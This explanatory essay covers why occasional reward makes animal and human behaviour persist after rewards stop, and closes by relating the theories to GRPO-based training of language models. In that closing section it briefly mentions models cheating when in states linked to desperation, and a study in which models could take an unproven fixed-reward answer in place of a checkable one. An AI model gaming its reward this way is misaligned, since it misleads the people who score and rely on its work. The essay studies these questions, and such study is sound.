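According to his theory, a rat starts each trip with a memory of how recent trips ended. If it remembers finding nothing and then finds food, that memory becomes a cue for running. It can also remember, within limits, how many trips in a row ended without food. When food stops altogether, the rat remembers a longer and longer run of failures. It keeps running as long as its current memory is similar enough to one that came before food in training.

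Suppose two rats each find food on half their trips. Rat A finds food on every second trip, while rat B has three failures in a row and then three successes. The table shows six trips from the middle of their training.

| Trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat A remembers | food | 1 failure | food | 1 failure | food | 1 failure |
| Rat A finds | nothing | food | nothing | food | nothing | food |
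| Rat B remembers | food | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures | food | food |
| Rat B finds | nothing | nothing | nothing | food | food | food |

Rat A learns to run after one failure, and rat B learns to run after three. Once the food stops, both soon remember ten failures in a row. That is more like three failures than like one, so rat B should keep running longer.

But rat A gets more practice. In these six trips, food follows a memory of failure three times for rat A and only once for rat B. To see how practice and similarity might combine, suppose that each such pairing closes a tenth of the gap between the cue's current strength and a maximum of 1. Suppose also that the cue loses a fifth of its strength for each step between the number of failures the rat learned to run after and the number it now remembers. If the rat learned to run after *n* failures and has had *m* pairings, the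 strength of its tendency to run after *k* failures is

*S*(*k*) = (1 − 0.9ᵐ) × 0.8^|*k* − *n*|.

If a rat runs whenever this is at least 0.1, the two rats compare as follows.

| Length of training | Rat | Pairings | Cue strength | Most failures after which it still runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 trips | A | 6 | 0.47 | 7 |
| 12 trips | B | 2 | 0.19 | 5 |
| 240 trips | A | 120 | 1.00 | 11 |
| 240 trips | B | 40 | 0.99 | 13 |

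After a little training, rat A lasts longer because its cue is stronger. After a lot of training, both cues are near full strength, and rat B lasts longer because its training was more like extinction. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, which leave out what rat B learns from finding nothing after one or two failures.

Capaldi describes experiments comparing rats that found food on every second trip with rats that found it on an irregular half of their trips, with up to three failures in a row. The alternating group kept going longer once the food stopped if training had been short, but the irregular group did after more training. In 1964, Gonzalez and Bitterman confirmed that longer runs of failures in training produce more persistence. Capaldi also reports that rats rewarded more often could outlast rats rewarded less often if the more rewarded rats had longer runs of failures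 in training.

In 1963, Capaldi, Hart and Stanley tested the role of memory more directly by placing rats straight into the box and feeding them there between an unrewarded trip and the next rewarded one. The rats started the next trip with a fresh memory of food, so reward could not make the memory of failure a cue for running. As the theory predicts, these rats gave up quickly when the food stopped, even though they had found nothing on many of their trips. When the extra food came in a box of a different brightness, the rats stayed persistent. Capaldi proposed that seeing the original runway again reminded them of the earlier failure.

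### Evidence that separates the theories

The order of rewards gives the clearest evidence for the sequential theory over frustration theory. In one comparison, some rats repeatedly received a small reward, then nothing, then a large reward, while others received a large reward, then nothing, then a small one. Both groups got the same amount of food and had the same number of failures, but the rats that found the large reward after the failure persisted longer. The sequential theory predicts this because the large reward makes the memory of failure a stronger cue. Capaldi argues that frustration theory cannot explain the difference, since the overall size of the rewards was the same.

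Frustration theory also has trouble explaining results from very short training. In a 1970 experiment by Capaldi and Waters, one group of rats made five trips down a runway without food and then five with food. Other groups made five or ten trips, all with food. The rats that started with five failures lasted longest in extinction. But they had never found food in the runway before those failures, so they had no reason to expect it, and its absence should not have frustrated them.

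Frustration theory better explains how rats' speed changes along the runway. Partially rewarded rats often run faster than constantly rewarded rats at the start but slower near the box. Frustration could energize them at first and then make them hesitate as they approach the place where they have been disappointed. Capaldi accepts that frustration theory can explain this pattern and that his own theory cannot.

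Hill and Spear ran a less conclusive test, giving rats only one trip a day after the food stopped. Rats that had found food less often in training still lasted longer. *Resistance to Extinction* treats this as a problem for Capaldi, arguing that a rat's memory of a run of failures would not last overnight. But the rats that learned an alternating pattern with 24 hours between trips could remember at least the previous day's outcome.

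Experiments that give the same animal both kinds of reward are harder to explain. In 1999, Robert Rescorla trained pigeons on a mix of trials in which some signals always led to food and others only sometimes did. When the food stopped, the birds responded longer to the signals that had been less reliable. Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, point out that this challenges both Amsel's and Capaldi's theories. A bird that has learned to respond when frustrated, or when it remembers a failure, should do so whichever signal it sees. The discrimination account has less trouble with the result, because the bird can learn separately how reliable each signal is.

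Seitz and colleagues propose a fourth explanation, that each unrewarded response teaches the animal a separate tendency not to respond to the signal. This tendency grows quickly at first and then more slowly. An animal that has had partial reward already has much of it when extinction begins, so further failures add little. After constant reward, the tendency starts from zero, so it grows quickly and the animal soon responds less.

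To test this, they trained four pigeons to peck a spot on a screen for grain. One colour signalled that pecks would always earn grain, and two others led to grain on a quarter of trials. With one of these two, the spot disappeared on trials without grain, so the birds could not practise pecking without reward. After the grain stopped, pecking fell about equally fast for the reliable colour and the colour with the disappearing spot, and more slowly for the other less reliable colour. The new theory predicts this, but the experiment used only four birds. The researchers also measured pecking relative to the first day without grain, when the birds pecked unusually often at the two colours that later showed the faster decline.

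The order of reward schedules can also affect persistence in a way that none of the main theories fully explains. Stewart Hulse gave one group of rats constant reward, then a regular pattern of rewards, then random rewards. Another group had the same three phases in the opposite order. The first group was about as persistent as rats that had random rewards throughout. The second group gave up even sooner than rats that had always had constant reward. The discrimination account can explain why the first group lasted longer than the second, but not why partial reward made the second group less persistent than rats that had never experienced it. The rats may have learned whether their rewards were becoming more or less predictable, as well as how often they came.

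### Does persistence carry over to another task?

The theories also differ over how far persistence should spread to other tasks. According to the discrimination account, a rat used to empty boxes in one runway has no particular reason to expect them on a different task. According to the frustration theory, a rat that has learned to keep going when frustrated should do so wherever it feels frustrated. Capaldi's theory also allows some transfer, but the experiment with boxes of different brightness suggests that memories of failure depend partly on the place.

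Amsel reports several ways that persistence transfers from one situation to another. In some experiments, rats always found food in a black runway but only some of the time in a white one. When the food stopped, they were more persistent in both runways than rats that had always found food in both. This result fits his theory, although it is hard to reconcile with Rescorla's finding that the same animal can persist more with one signal than with another.

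In 1964, Ross trained hungry rats to run for food, with either constant or partial reward. He then made them thirsty and trained them to run for water in a different setting, with water on every trip. When the water stopped, the rats that had received partial food rewards kept running for longer, so the persistence they had learned carried over to a new place, need and reward. But among rats that had learned to climb for their food instead of run, those with partial rewards stopped running sooner. The rats seem to have learned to respond to frustration with a particular action, and this helped only if the action suited the new task.

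*Can Surprising Nonreward and Adjunctive Behavior Influence Each Other?* (Rick, Donaire and colleagues, 2018) tested transfer between a runway and a running wheel. Rats that receive small amounts of food at intervals often run in a wheel between deliveries, although running doesn't bring the food sooner. If frustration with the wait makes them run, partial reward in a runway should make them run more in the wheel.

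In the first experiment, eight rats found food on all 50 trips down a runway, and eight others found it on 25 of 50. All 16 then spent an hour a day for 30 days in a chamber with a running wheel, where they received a food pellet every minute. The rats that had found food on only half their trips ran somewhat more, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers looked separately at the middle ten days, they found a significant difference on only one, which could easily be due to chance.

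The second experiment reversed the order. Eight new rats first had the wheel and a pellet every minute, while eight others had the wheel but received all 60 pellets at the start of the hour. Every rat then learned to run down the runway, with food on every trip. When the food stopped, the two groups did not differ in how quickly they slowed down, so this experiment found no transfer.

With only eight rats in each group, the experiments could have missed a modest effect, and Rick and colleagues suggest that longer runway training might have produced a stronger one. Waiting for food in the chamber also may not have frustrated the rats, in which case Amsel's theory would not predict any transfer between the two tasks. The results are therefore better evidence against frustration as an explanation of wheel running than against Ross's finding.

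### Can frustration explain too much?

In an earlier experiment, published in 1975, Thomka and Rosellini gave rats partial or constant reward in a runway, then put them in a chamber where food came at intervals and water was always available. The rats that had received partial reward drank less than the others. Thomka and Rosellini concluded that these rats had learned to tolerate frustration and so had less need to drink. Rick and colleagues started from the same theory but predicted that partial reward would make rats run more in the wheel.

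They suggest that running in a runway might encourage running in a wheel but interfere with drinking. However, they also cite a 2015 study in which learning to cope with smaller rewards carried over between running and drinking. If researchers decide which actions are compatible after seeing the result, the theory can fit either an increase or a decrease.

Critics have made the same complaint about explanations of extinction in general. Researchers have used frustration to explain why animals sometimes respond faster just after rewards stop. Skinner used it to explain why they respond less, on the grounds that a frustrated pigeon flaps and moves about instead of pecking. Even in Amsel's theory, partial reward can have opposite results. A rat may never get past the conflict in the third stage, or it may learn to avoid the box, in which case it gives up sooner than a rat that had constant reward.

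The complaint is strongest when someone brings in frustration only after seeing what an animal did. Amsel's theory makes a more specific prediction, which experiments could have disproved, that larger rewards will have opposite effects after constant and partial reward. But some changes in behaviour may need no emotional explanation. Seitz and colleagues' pigeons had three seconds to eat after each rewarded peck, in trials that lasted only 20 seconds, so they had more time to peck once the grain stopped.

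## When does occasional reward fail to produce persistence?

Occasional reward does not always make behaviour last longer. Once food stops, a pigeon usually keeps pecking longer under a signal where it earned food often than under one where it earned food rarely. When researchers matched the amount of food mice got per second, the mice lost a habit equally fast after constant and partial reward. Workers who get a bonus only some of the time often do less work than those who get one every time.

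### Behavioural momentum

The psychologist John Nevin trained pigeons with two alternating signals. Pecking earned food about 60 times an hour during one signal and 20 times an hour during the other. Both schedules were partial, because the food came at irregular intervals and most pecks earned nothing. When Nevin then gave the birds free food between signals, they pecked less during both, but the drop was proportionally smaller during the richer one. The result was similar when he stopped the food altogether. Nevin and Grace (2000) review many such experiments in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*. Behavior was more persistent during the richer signal in nearly all of them, although results with drugs were less consistent.

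Nevin's explanation, behavioural momentum theory, treats the rate of a behaviour like an object's speed and its resistance to disruption like the object's mass. A gust of wind slows a beach ball more than a bowling ball rolling at the same speed. The rate depends mainly on how closely reward is tied to the response. Resistance depends mainly on how much reward the animal has had while the signal was present, whether or not the response produced that reward.

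Response rate and resistance to extinction can therefore move in opposite directions. *Behavioral Momentum Theory* (Podlesnik and DeLeon, 2015) describes a 1990 experiment in which pigeons could earn food 60 times an hour by pecking either a red key or a green one. While the key was red, they also got free food, so they received about five times as much food in total as when it was green. The birds pecked the red key more slowly, presumably because much of the food came without pecking. But when the researchers stopped all the food, pecking fell by a smaller proportion on the red key than on the green one.

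A second experiment gave the birds two keys at once. Under one signal, pecking the right key earned food 15 times an hour and pecking the left key earned it 45 times. Under another, the right key's rate was the same but pecking the left key earned nothing. The birds pecked the right key less when pecking the left key also earned food, yet their right-key pecking was harder to disrupt. It was about as hard to disrupt as under a third signal, where pecking the right key earned food 60 times an hour. Reward for one action had made a different action more persistent. Researchers have since found similar effects in goldfish, rats and people, including students who were offered a puzzle book while they were typing.

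This complicates treatment, because a common way to reduce a harmful behaviour is to reward a better one. Nevin and Grace describe a child who stole food less often after being rewarded for eating properly. But when staff physically blocked the thefts, the child kept trying for far longer than without those rewards. That is only one case, but clinicians take the problem seriously. *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24 sets of data on ways to prevent relapse, including less frequent reward and longer treatment.

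### One equation for both results

On its own, the idea that reward adds mass gets the partial-reinforcement effect wrong, since constant reward is the richest schedule of all. Nevin and Grace therefore proposed that extinction disrupts behaviour in two ways. The response stops earning anything, and the situation also changes because food no longer appears. The second change is larger for an animal that was getting a lot of food. In symbols,

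log(*B*ₜ / *B*₀) = −*t*(*c* + *dr*) / *r*ᵇ.

- *B*₀ is the rate of responding before extinction, and *B*ₜ is the rate after time *t* in extinction. The logarithm is to base 10, so a value of −1 means that responding has fallen to a tenth.
- *t* is the time in extinction, measured here in one-hour sessions.
- *r* is the number of rewards per hour during training.
- *c* is the disruption that comes from responses no longer earning reward.
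- *d* is the disruption that comes from the change in the situation, for each reward per hour that the animal has lost.
- *b* sets how much a higher reward rate adds to resistance. Podlesnik and DeLeon put it at about 0.5.

The table uses the illustrative values *c* = 1, *d* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.5. The decline is how much the logarithm falls in each session.

| Rewards per hour in training | Decline per session | Responding left after three sessions | Rewards missed before responding halves |
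|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.30 | 13% | 15 |
| 60 | 0.21 | 24% | 87 |
| 2,000 | 0.47 | 4% | 1,282 |

Going from 15 to 60 rewards an hour strengthens the behaviour more than it adds to the disruption, so responding lasts longer after the richer schedule. Rewarding every response can easily give a pigeon 2,000 rewards an hour, and at that rate the disruption outweighs the extra strength and responding falls fastest. A researcher would therefore conclude that frequent reward builds or weakens persistence depending on whether they compared only the first two rows or only the last two.

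The decline is slowest when *r* = *bc* / ((1 − *b*)*d*), which is 100 rewards an hour with these values. Nevin and Grace fitted the equation to data from the 1990 experiment with two keys and got *b* = 0.35 and *d* = 0.001, so the slowest decline would be at roughly 500 rewards an hour. The fit was close, but they had adjusted four numbers to match nine averages, and the data covered only two overall reward rates. They did not consider this a good test of the equation. They also pointed out that the equation predicts only a decline, whereas animals often respond faster for a while when rewards stop.

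The equation has a more serious problem when each animal works under only one schedule. Rats trained this way earned food at average intervals from 16 minutes down to 15 seconds, or about 4 to 240 rewards an hour. The more often they had earned food, the faster their responding declined when food stopped. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the equation can match this pattern only if *d* is at least 0.27, 27 times the value in the table. It does not explain why losing food should be so much more disruptive to an animal that has known only one schedule.

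Nevin (2012) acknowledged that single schedules and pairs of signalled schedules give different results. Bell and Baum (2021), in *Resistance to extinction versus extinction as discrimination*, went further and treated the result from signalled pairs as an anomaly, favouring the discrimination account.

### Counting missed rewards

The psychologists C. R. Gallistel and John Gibbon suggested in 2000 that animals learn how often reward comes, and stop responding when they have gone too long without it. This rate-estimation account is one way to explain why missed rewards might matter more than unrewarded responses.

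Suppose that pigeon A gets food every time a light comes on, and pigeon B gets it one time in ten. Once the food stops, each bird halves its pecking after about 50 missed rewards, roughly the number found in experiments. Pigeon A reaches that point after 50 lights and pigeon B after 500. Pigeon B therefore persists through ten times as many lights, but the partial-reinforcement effect disappears when persistence is measured in missed rewards. *Extinction from a rationalist perspective* (Gallistel, 2012) presents data from pigeons that show this pattern. As food became rarer in training, the number of unrewarded trials before the birds gave up rose in proportion, while the number of missed rewards stayed about the same.

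Gallistel also uses the account to criticize theories in which each unrewarded response weakens a habit. When food comes after an unpredictable number of pecks, no particular peck should have produced it, so there is no moment at which a reward fails to arrive. A bird on a lean schedule also pecks steadily between rewards, whereas it should slow down if every unrewarded peck weakened the habit.

Counting missed rewards is also sensible. If reward has a small probability *p* on each trial, the probability of *k* unrewarded trials in a row is close to *e*^(−*pk*), where *e* is about 2.718 and *pk* is the number of missed rewards. Fifty unrewarded trials with a one in ten chance of reward and 500 with a one in a hundred chance both amount to five missed rewards, and each run has a probability of between 0.5% and 0.7%. But like Skinner's pigeon, pigeon B carries on long after the evidence of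 a change is overwhelming. If nothing had changed, it would see 500 unrewarded lights in a row about once in 10²³ attempts.

The number of missed rewards does not always stay the same either. In all the data that Nevin reviewed in 2012, animals trained with more frequent reward missed more rewards before their responding halved. The last column of the table above shows the same pattern. The rats on single schedules also seemed more persistent after frequent reward when researchers counted missed rewards instead of time. So the choice of unit can reverse the effect as well as remove it.

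*Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* (Sanderson, Austen and colleagues, 2025) tested the account by separating how often a signal led to food from how much food it brought per second. For some mice, a sound lasted 20 seconds on average and always ended with a sugar pellet. For others, it lasted 10 seconds on average and ended with a pellet half the time. Both groups averaged one pellet for every 20 seconds of sound. When the pellets stopped, the groups did not differ reliably in how quickly they stopped checking the food tray during the sound. In a second experiment, each mouse learned both kinds of signal, and again partial reward did not slow extinction.

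This is what the rate-estimation account predicts, but the evidence is weak. The first experiment's results were only two to three times as likely if partial reward had no effect as if it had one. Sanderson and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which partial reward did slow extinction in rats, even though the reward rates matched. *The partial reinforcement extinction effect depends on learning* (2019) concludes from further work with rats that the effect depends on what the animals learn from unrewarded trials. That conclusion fits the frustration and sequential theories better than a simple count of missed rewards.

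### What partial reward costs during training

Partial reward may make behaviour less common while rewards continue, even when it makes the behaviour last longer after they stop. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, Hochman and Erev (2013) measured both effects in the same people. They asked 24 students to choose between two unmarked buttons 200 times for money. After each choice, the students saw what both buttons had paid.

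One button always gave eight points. For the first 100 choices, the second button gave an average of nine. For 11 of the students, it gave nine points every time, and for the other 13 it gave 17 points half the time and one point otherwise. Because the average was the same for both groups, any difference between them had to come from the pattern of rewards. For the last 100 choices, the second button gave everyone only one point, which served as extinction.

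| How often students chose the button that was better at first | Constant reward | Partial reward |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 choices | 92% | 68% |
| Last 100 choices | 3% | 6% |
| All 200 choices | 48% | 36% |

The students with partial reward persisted longer, but they chose the button only about three more times in the last 100 choices, after choosing it 24 fewer times in the first 100. Those extra choices also cost them money, since the other button now paid eight times as much. Much of this persistence was perseveration by the standard of the locked-chest puzzle.

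Hochman and Erev explain both differences with a model they call contingent sampling. In this model, before each choice, a person remembers earlier occasions that followed the same recent outcomes, and picks the button that paid more on average on those occasions. The version that best fitted the results used the last four outcomes.

Suppose the variable button has just given one point four times in a row. This happens about six times in 100 choices when high and low rewards are equally likely. About half the time, the next reward in training was 17 points, so early in extinction the student may well remember that a high reward often follows such a run. A student who always got nine points has no such memories from training. Once extinction has produced four low rewards, all of that student's relevant memories are reasons to choose the other button.

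Relying on a few memories also explains the mistakes during training. Six payments from the variable button average more than eight points only if at least three of them are 17s. About 34% of the time, six payments will include two or fewer 17s, and a student relying on those memories would choose the worse button. In the experiment, students with partial reward chose it 32% of the time. The close match is partly luck, because the number of relevant memories changes over training, but it shows that small samples could produce about this many errors.

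The model also predicts that partial reward will do better overall when the alternative is poor enough. In a second experiment, with 49 students, the alternative was a steady button that paid either five points or two. Partial reward reduced choices of the other button from 50% to 34% over the whole experiment when the steady button paid five, but raised them from 51% to 58% when it paid two. A rival model, based on a weighted average of past payments, had fitted the first experiment slightly better but wrongly predicted that the schedules would produce similar behaviour in the second. Another version of the experiment, in which the payments could change after any choice, gave similar results to the first two.

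Partial reward sometimes lowers accuracy during training by only slightly more than it raises accuracy in extinction. In *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children*, children learned a rule for a sequence of responses. With constant reward, 75% of their responses were correct during training and 51% in extinction. With partial reward, the figures were 66% and 59%.

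### Evidence from workplaces

Hochman and Erev point out that field research has mostly contradicted the advice, often given in textbooks, to use occasional reward to keep people working. For example, Yukl and colleagues reported in 1976 that tree planters were less productive under partial reward than under constant reward. Hochman and Erev also cite research with beaver trappers, and note that partial reward could reduce performance even when it paid more on average.

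These findings are compatible with the laboratory effect because the two kinds of study measured different things. The field studies mostly measured how well a payment scheme worked overall, while the laboratory experiments measured how long people or animals continued after rewards had stopped. A scheme can easily do worse on the first measure and better on the second. Hochman and Erev suggest that physical effort explains the field results. Planting trees and trapping beavers are hard work, so working less hard is an attractive alternative, much like the button that gave eight points.

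### When the effect can be relied on

The partial-reinforcement effect is most dependable when one group has had constant reward and another partial reward, and researchers count each group's responses after rewards stop. It is less dependable when the same learner has had both schedules. Rescorla's pigeons still showed the usual effect, but in experiments by the psychologist Frode Svartdal, people gave up sooner on the task that had been rewarded less often. *Affective–associative two-process theory* suggests this may be because both of Svartdal's schedules rewarded the same response, so what people learned under one could affect how they behaved under the other.

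The kind of disruption matters too, because occasional reward has an advantage mainly when the reward itself changes. Some therapists have recommended occasional reward so that patients' progress will survive the end of treatment. But patients also have to cope with distractions and the pull of old habits, and Nevin and Grace argue that frequent reward protects better against those.

Finally, partial reward has to be enough to establish the behaviour, and whether it is depends on how tempting the alternatives are. Hochman and Erev give the example of a factory supervisor who wants workers to test every item they make but can watch only some of the workers at a time. If the test is quick, an occasional reward may be enough to keep workers testing when she isn't watching. If it is demanding, they have more to gain by skipping it, and she would probably do better to reward every test she sees.

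## What in AI training corresponds to effort, occasional reward and extinction?

AI training resembles the experiments with rats most closely within a single attempt at a task. When an agent's first two commands fail and its third works, reward follows a run of failures, much as it did for Capaldi's rats. The comparison is weaker for effort and extinction. Extra work doesn't lower a model's reward unless its developers add a penalty for it. Cutting off all reward, which makes a pigeon stop pecking, can leave a model's behaviour unchanged.

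| In animal experiments | Nearest counterpart for a model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of recent failures | The text of the current attempt | The next attempt starts with a clean text |
| Occasional reward | Some attempts at a problem succeed | Constant success teaches the model nothing |
| Unpleasant effort | The tokens it writes | Tokens cost nothing unless the reward falls with length |
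| Secondary reward | A learned estimate of the final reward | Group-average methods have no such estimate |
| Extinction | Use after training, or more training without reward | Neither need change the weights |
| Frustration | Internal activity linked to desperation | Experiments tie it to cheating, not to persistence |

### Failures inside one attempt

In Capaldi's theory, a memory of failure becomes a cue for running when reward follows it. For a language model, the text of the attempt so far can serve as that memory. After two failed commands, the text contains both commands and both error messages. If the model tries a third command and the attempt succeeds, training makes it more likely to try again after similar text. Capaldi's theory would predict that a model whose successes come after ten failures will keep trying longer than one whose successes come after two, even if both succeed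 equally often.

A model can reread the exact wording of every error it met during an attempt, as long as the attempt fits into the amount of text it can process at once, whereas a rat has only a limited memory of a run of failures.

Training also treats the failed steps differently. Suppose that eight attempts at a problem all begin with the same two failed commands. Three then stop and five continue, and two of those five succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so the two successes have an advantage of 0.75 each and the other six attempts have −0.25 each. These add up to zero, as the advantages in a group always do. In the simplest version of the group-average method, GRPO, anything that all eight attempts share, including the two failed commands, therefore becomes neither more nor less likely. Training acts on what the attempts did differently, which here includes the choice to continue.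 A useless command can still become a habit if it appears more often in the successful attempts than in the others.

An error message also differs somewhat from a missing reward. A rat that finds an empty box doesn't get the food it expected, whereas a model receives its reward, a single number, only when the attempt is over, and any error message before then is just more text. This is a minor problem for Capaldi's theory, in which failure only has to serve as a cue, but a bigger one for Amsel's, in which frustration depends on expecting a reward and not getting it.

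### Success and failure across attempts

We could instead compare a whole attempt to one trip down the runway, so that a model that succeeds half the time would be on partial reinforcement. But unlike a rat, which remembers its last trip, a model starts each attempt with only the task, so earlier results can affect it only through changes to its weights. Rats given food on every second trip learned to run faster on those trips, but a model rewarded on every second attempt would have nothing in its text to show which attempts would be rewarded.

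GRPO also learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts. The table shows how strongly a group of eight attempts pushes the model toward what the successful ones did.

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Total for all successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Constant reward works well for teaching a rat to run, but a model learns as little when every attempt in a group succeeds as when every attempt fails. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) calculates that if each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, a group of *g* attempts will all succeed or all fail with probability *p*ᵍ + (1 − *p*)ᵍ. At the worst point of the training it describes, 85% of groups carried no signal. With groups of eight, a success rate of 2% would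 produce that figure, while a success rate of 50% would leave fewer than one group in a hundred without a signal.

Learning can stop altogether when attempts at the same prompt no longer differ. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts but did learn from a set of 1,000. Each of the 30 prompts would have come up about 80 times, and the suggested explanation is that the attempts at most of them had stopped differing. This is a plausible guess, since the researchers did not report how many groups of attempts were uniform.

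According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), one newer method replaces such groups with fresh ones whose scores differ, and another creates advantages from how uncertain the model was about each token. Under the plain method, though, a model learns only from problems that it solves sometimes but not always. The plain method therefore cannot train a comparison model with constant reward, which a test of the partial-reinforcement effect needs.

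### Effort

Eisenberger's theory assumes that animals dislike effort. The obvious measure of a model's effort is the number of tokens it writes, but plain outcome reward gives a success 1 whether it took three commands or three hundred. In the earlier calculation with two levers, the penalty for effort, *c*, would be zero from the start, and training could not lower it. Learned industriousness explains how an animal comes to dislike effort less, so it has little to explain in a system that was never penalized for effort.

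Developers can add a penalty for effort by making the reward fall with length. Suppose they subtract 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens, stopping takes 1,000 tokens, continuing takes 6,000, and 40% of the attempts that continue succeed. Continuing then earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, while stopping earns −0.1, so stopping gets the higher reward. Without the penalty, continuing would earn 0.4 and stopping would earn 0. The penalty gives the model something like the law of least effort, but it doesn't lead to learned industriousness, because the penalty per token stays where the developers set it, whereas the rat's dislike of effort weakens with experience.

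Some versions of GRPO could encourage long attempts, even though nobody meant to reward effort. They average over the tokens of each response, as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes, so that long responses don't count for more than short ones. An advantage of −0.25 then weakens each token of a 1,000-token failure only a tenth as much as each token of a 100-token failure.

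Models don't seem to avoid difficult work when they have a choice. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports giving several models pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and asking them to complete the one they preferred. Difficulty was among the best predictors of their choices, and the link was strongest for Mythos Preview. Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones. Because the tasks rated as difficult were also mostly the novel and complex ones, the result is weak evidence that models value effort itself.

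Eisenberger's explanation of transfer may fit AI models better than his claim that effort is unpleasant. He thought that learning carries over to new tasks because effort feels similar across tasks. A model may likewise have some internal state common to many long and difficult tasks. Training could then make the model more likely to continue whenever it is in that state, including on new tasks, without having to reduce any dislike of effort.

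### Secondary reward

Some reinforcement-learning methods train a second network, called a value model, to estimate the final reward from the text so far. A rise in this estimate is a close equivalent of a stamp on a café's loyalty card, because the step that caused it can receive credit before the attempt ends. For example, if a passing test raises the estimate from 0.25 to 0.7, the commands that led to the passing test can receive an advantage of 0.45.

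GRPO has no value model and uses the group's average score instead, so it gives no separate credit when a test passes halfway through an attempt.

Even a value model would not necessarily make effort rewarding. If most attempts with many failures end badly, each new failure will lower the model's estimate of the final reward, perhaps from 0.25 to 0.15, and the failed command will receive an advantage of −0.10. A long struggle would become a sign of likely failure, as Clay and colleagues suggest it does for people who are rewarded only for success. To give effort the value that Eisenberger described, developers would have to reward effort directly or train on tasks where a long struggle usually ends well.

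### Extinction

Extinction could correspond to three situations for a model. One is ordinary use after training, when the weights normally stay fixed, so failing at a thousand tasks doesn't change how likely the model is to persist when it starts the next one.

Another possible counterpart of extinction is repeated failure within a single task. A model may well be less likely to continue after reading twenty error messages than after reading one. This fits the discrimination account, since each error is further evidence that the method no longer works. But the effect ends with the task, whereas Hill and Spear's rats, which made only one trip a day after the food stopped, could carry what they had learned from one day to the next.

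The closest match to disconnecting Skinner's grain tray is to continue training with every reward set to zero. Under plain GRPO, every advantage is then zero, so the model never unlearns anything. Many versions add a penalty, the KL term, that keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* notes that this term still acts when all the rewards in a group are the same. The penalty could slowly return the model to its old behaviour, but the missing rewards would not be the cause.

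A training method that keeps a running estimate of reward would produce behaviour more like an animal's. Suppose the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the estimate, and the estimate then moves a tenth of the way toward the latest result. After constant reward, the estimate is 1 when extinction begins, so the advantages are −1, −0.9, −0.81 and so on, eventually adding up to −10. After reward on half the attempts, the estimate starts at 0.5 and the advantages add up to −5. In total, training therefore pushes twice as hard against behaviour it used to reward every time. That could produce a partial-reinforcement effect, although the result would also depend on how strong each habit was when the rewards stopped.

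Under GRPO, withholding reward does not make a model less persistent unless some other behaviour scores better on the same problem. The obvious candidate is to stop and tell the user.

### Paying a model to stop

Of the eight attempts described above, three stopped after two failures. The other five continued, and two of them succeeded. The five that continued have a total advantage of 2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = +0.75, and the three that stopped have a total of 3 × (−0.25) = −0.75. Training therefore makes the model more likely to continue.

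Now suppose that the scoring program gives a reward of 0.5 for an honest report of being stuck. The average reward rises to (2 + 3 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.4375. The total for continuing becomes 2 × 0.5625 − 3 × 0.4375, or about −0.19. The total for stopping becomes 3 × 0.0625, or about +0.19, so training on the same eight attempts now teaches the model to stop.

| Pay for an honest report | Average reward | Total for continuing | Total for stopping |
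|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.325 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.19 | +0.19 |

In general, if *m* attempts continue, *k* of those succeed, *s* attempts stop, *N* is the total number of attempts and *b* is the pay for stopping, the total for continuing is

(*ms* / *N*) × (*k*/*m* − *b*).

Training pushes the model to continue if the reward for stopping is below the success rate of the attempts that continue, and to stop if it is above that rate, which here is two out of five, or 0.4. If stopping earns no reward, even a success rate of one in a thousand would push the model to continue, although most groups of eight attempts would contain no success and have no effect.

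Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a rule of this kind. Their models chose between an answer that always earned a fixed reward and one that earned a reward only if a checking program accepted the evidence for it. Under the rule, a model should keep giving the checkable answer if its success rate times the reward for success is greater than the fixed reward. In one task, the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules. It could say yes without proof and collect the fixed reward, or say no and show everything that did follow. The researchers trained models in seven settings, including one that rewarded "I don't know" on school mathematics. In the runs where the rule favoured the checkable answer, no model ended up abandoning it.

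When the expected reward was slightly below the threshold, the results depended on whether the model could improve. Checkable answers still earn some reward at that level, and practice can raise the success rate enough to cross the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov also ran a lottery that rewarded these answers at random, at the model's original success rate, however good the evidence was. With the expected reward 5% below the threshold, all four runs with a real checker recovered, and all four runs with the lottery collapsed. Most experiments on partial reinforcement are also lotteries, since a rat that finds food on a random half of its trips cannot improve its chances by running better. A model trained with outcome reward usually can improve its chances, so the two kinds of occasional reward may have different effects even when they occur equally often.

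The results also depended on the order of the rewards. A model trained from the start with a reward 8% below the threshold gave the right checkable answer at most 47% of the time after 160 steps. When the same model was first trained with generous rewards, it stayed at 67% or more in all three runs after the reward was cut to that level. A reward can thus be too small to establish a behaviour but large enough to maintain it. Similarly, Skinner's pigeon would presumably never have learned to peck if it had needed 900 pecks to get its first grain.

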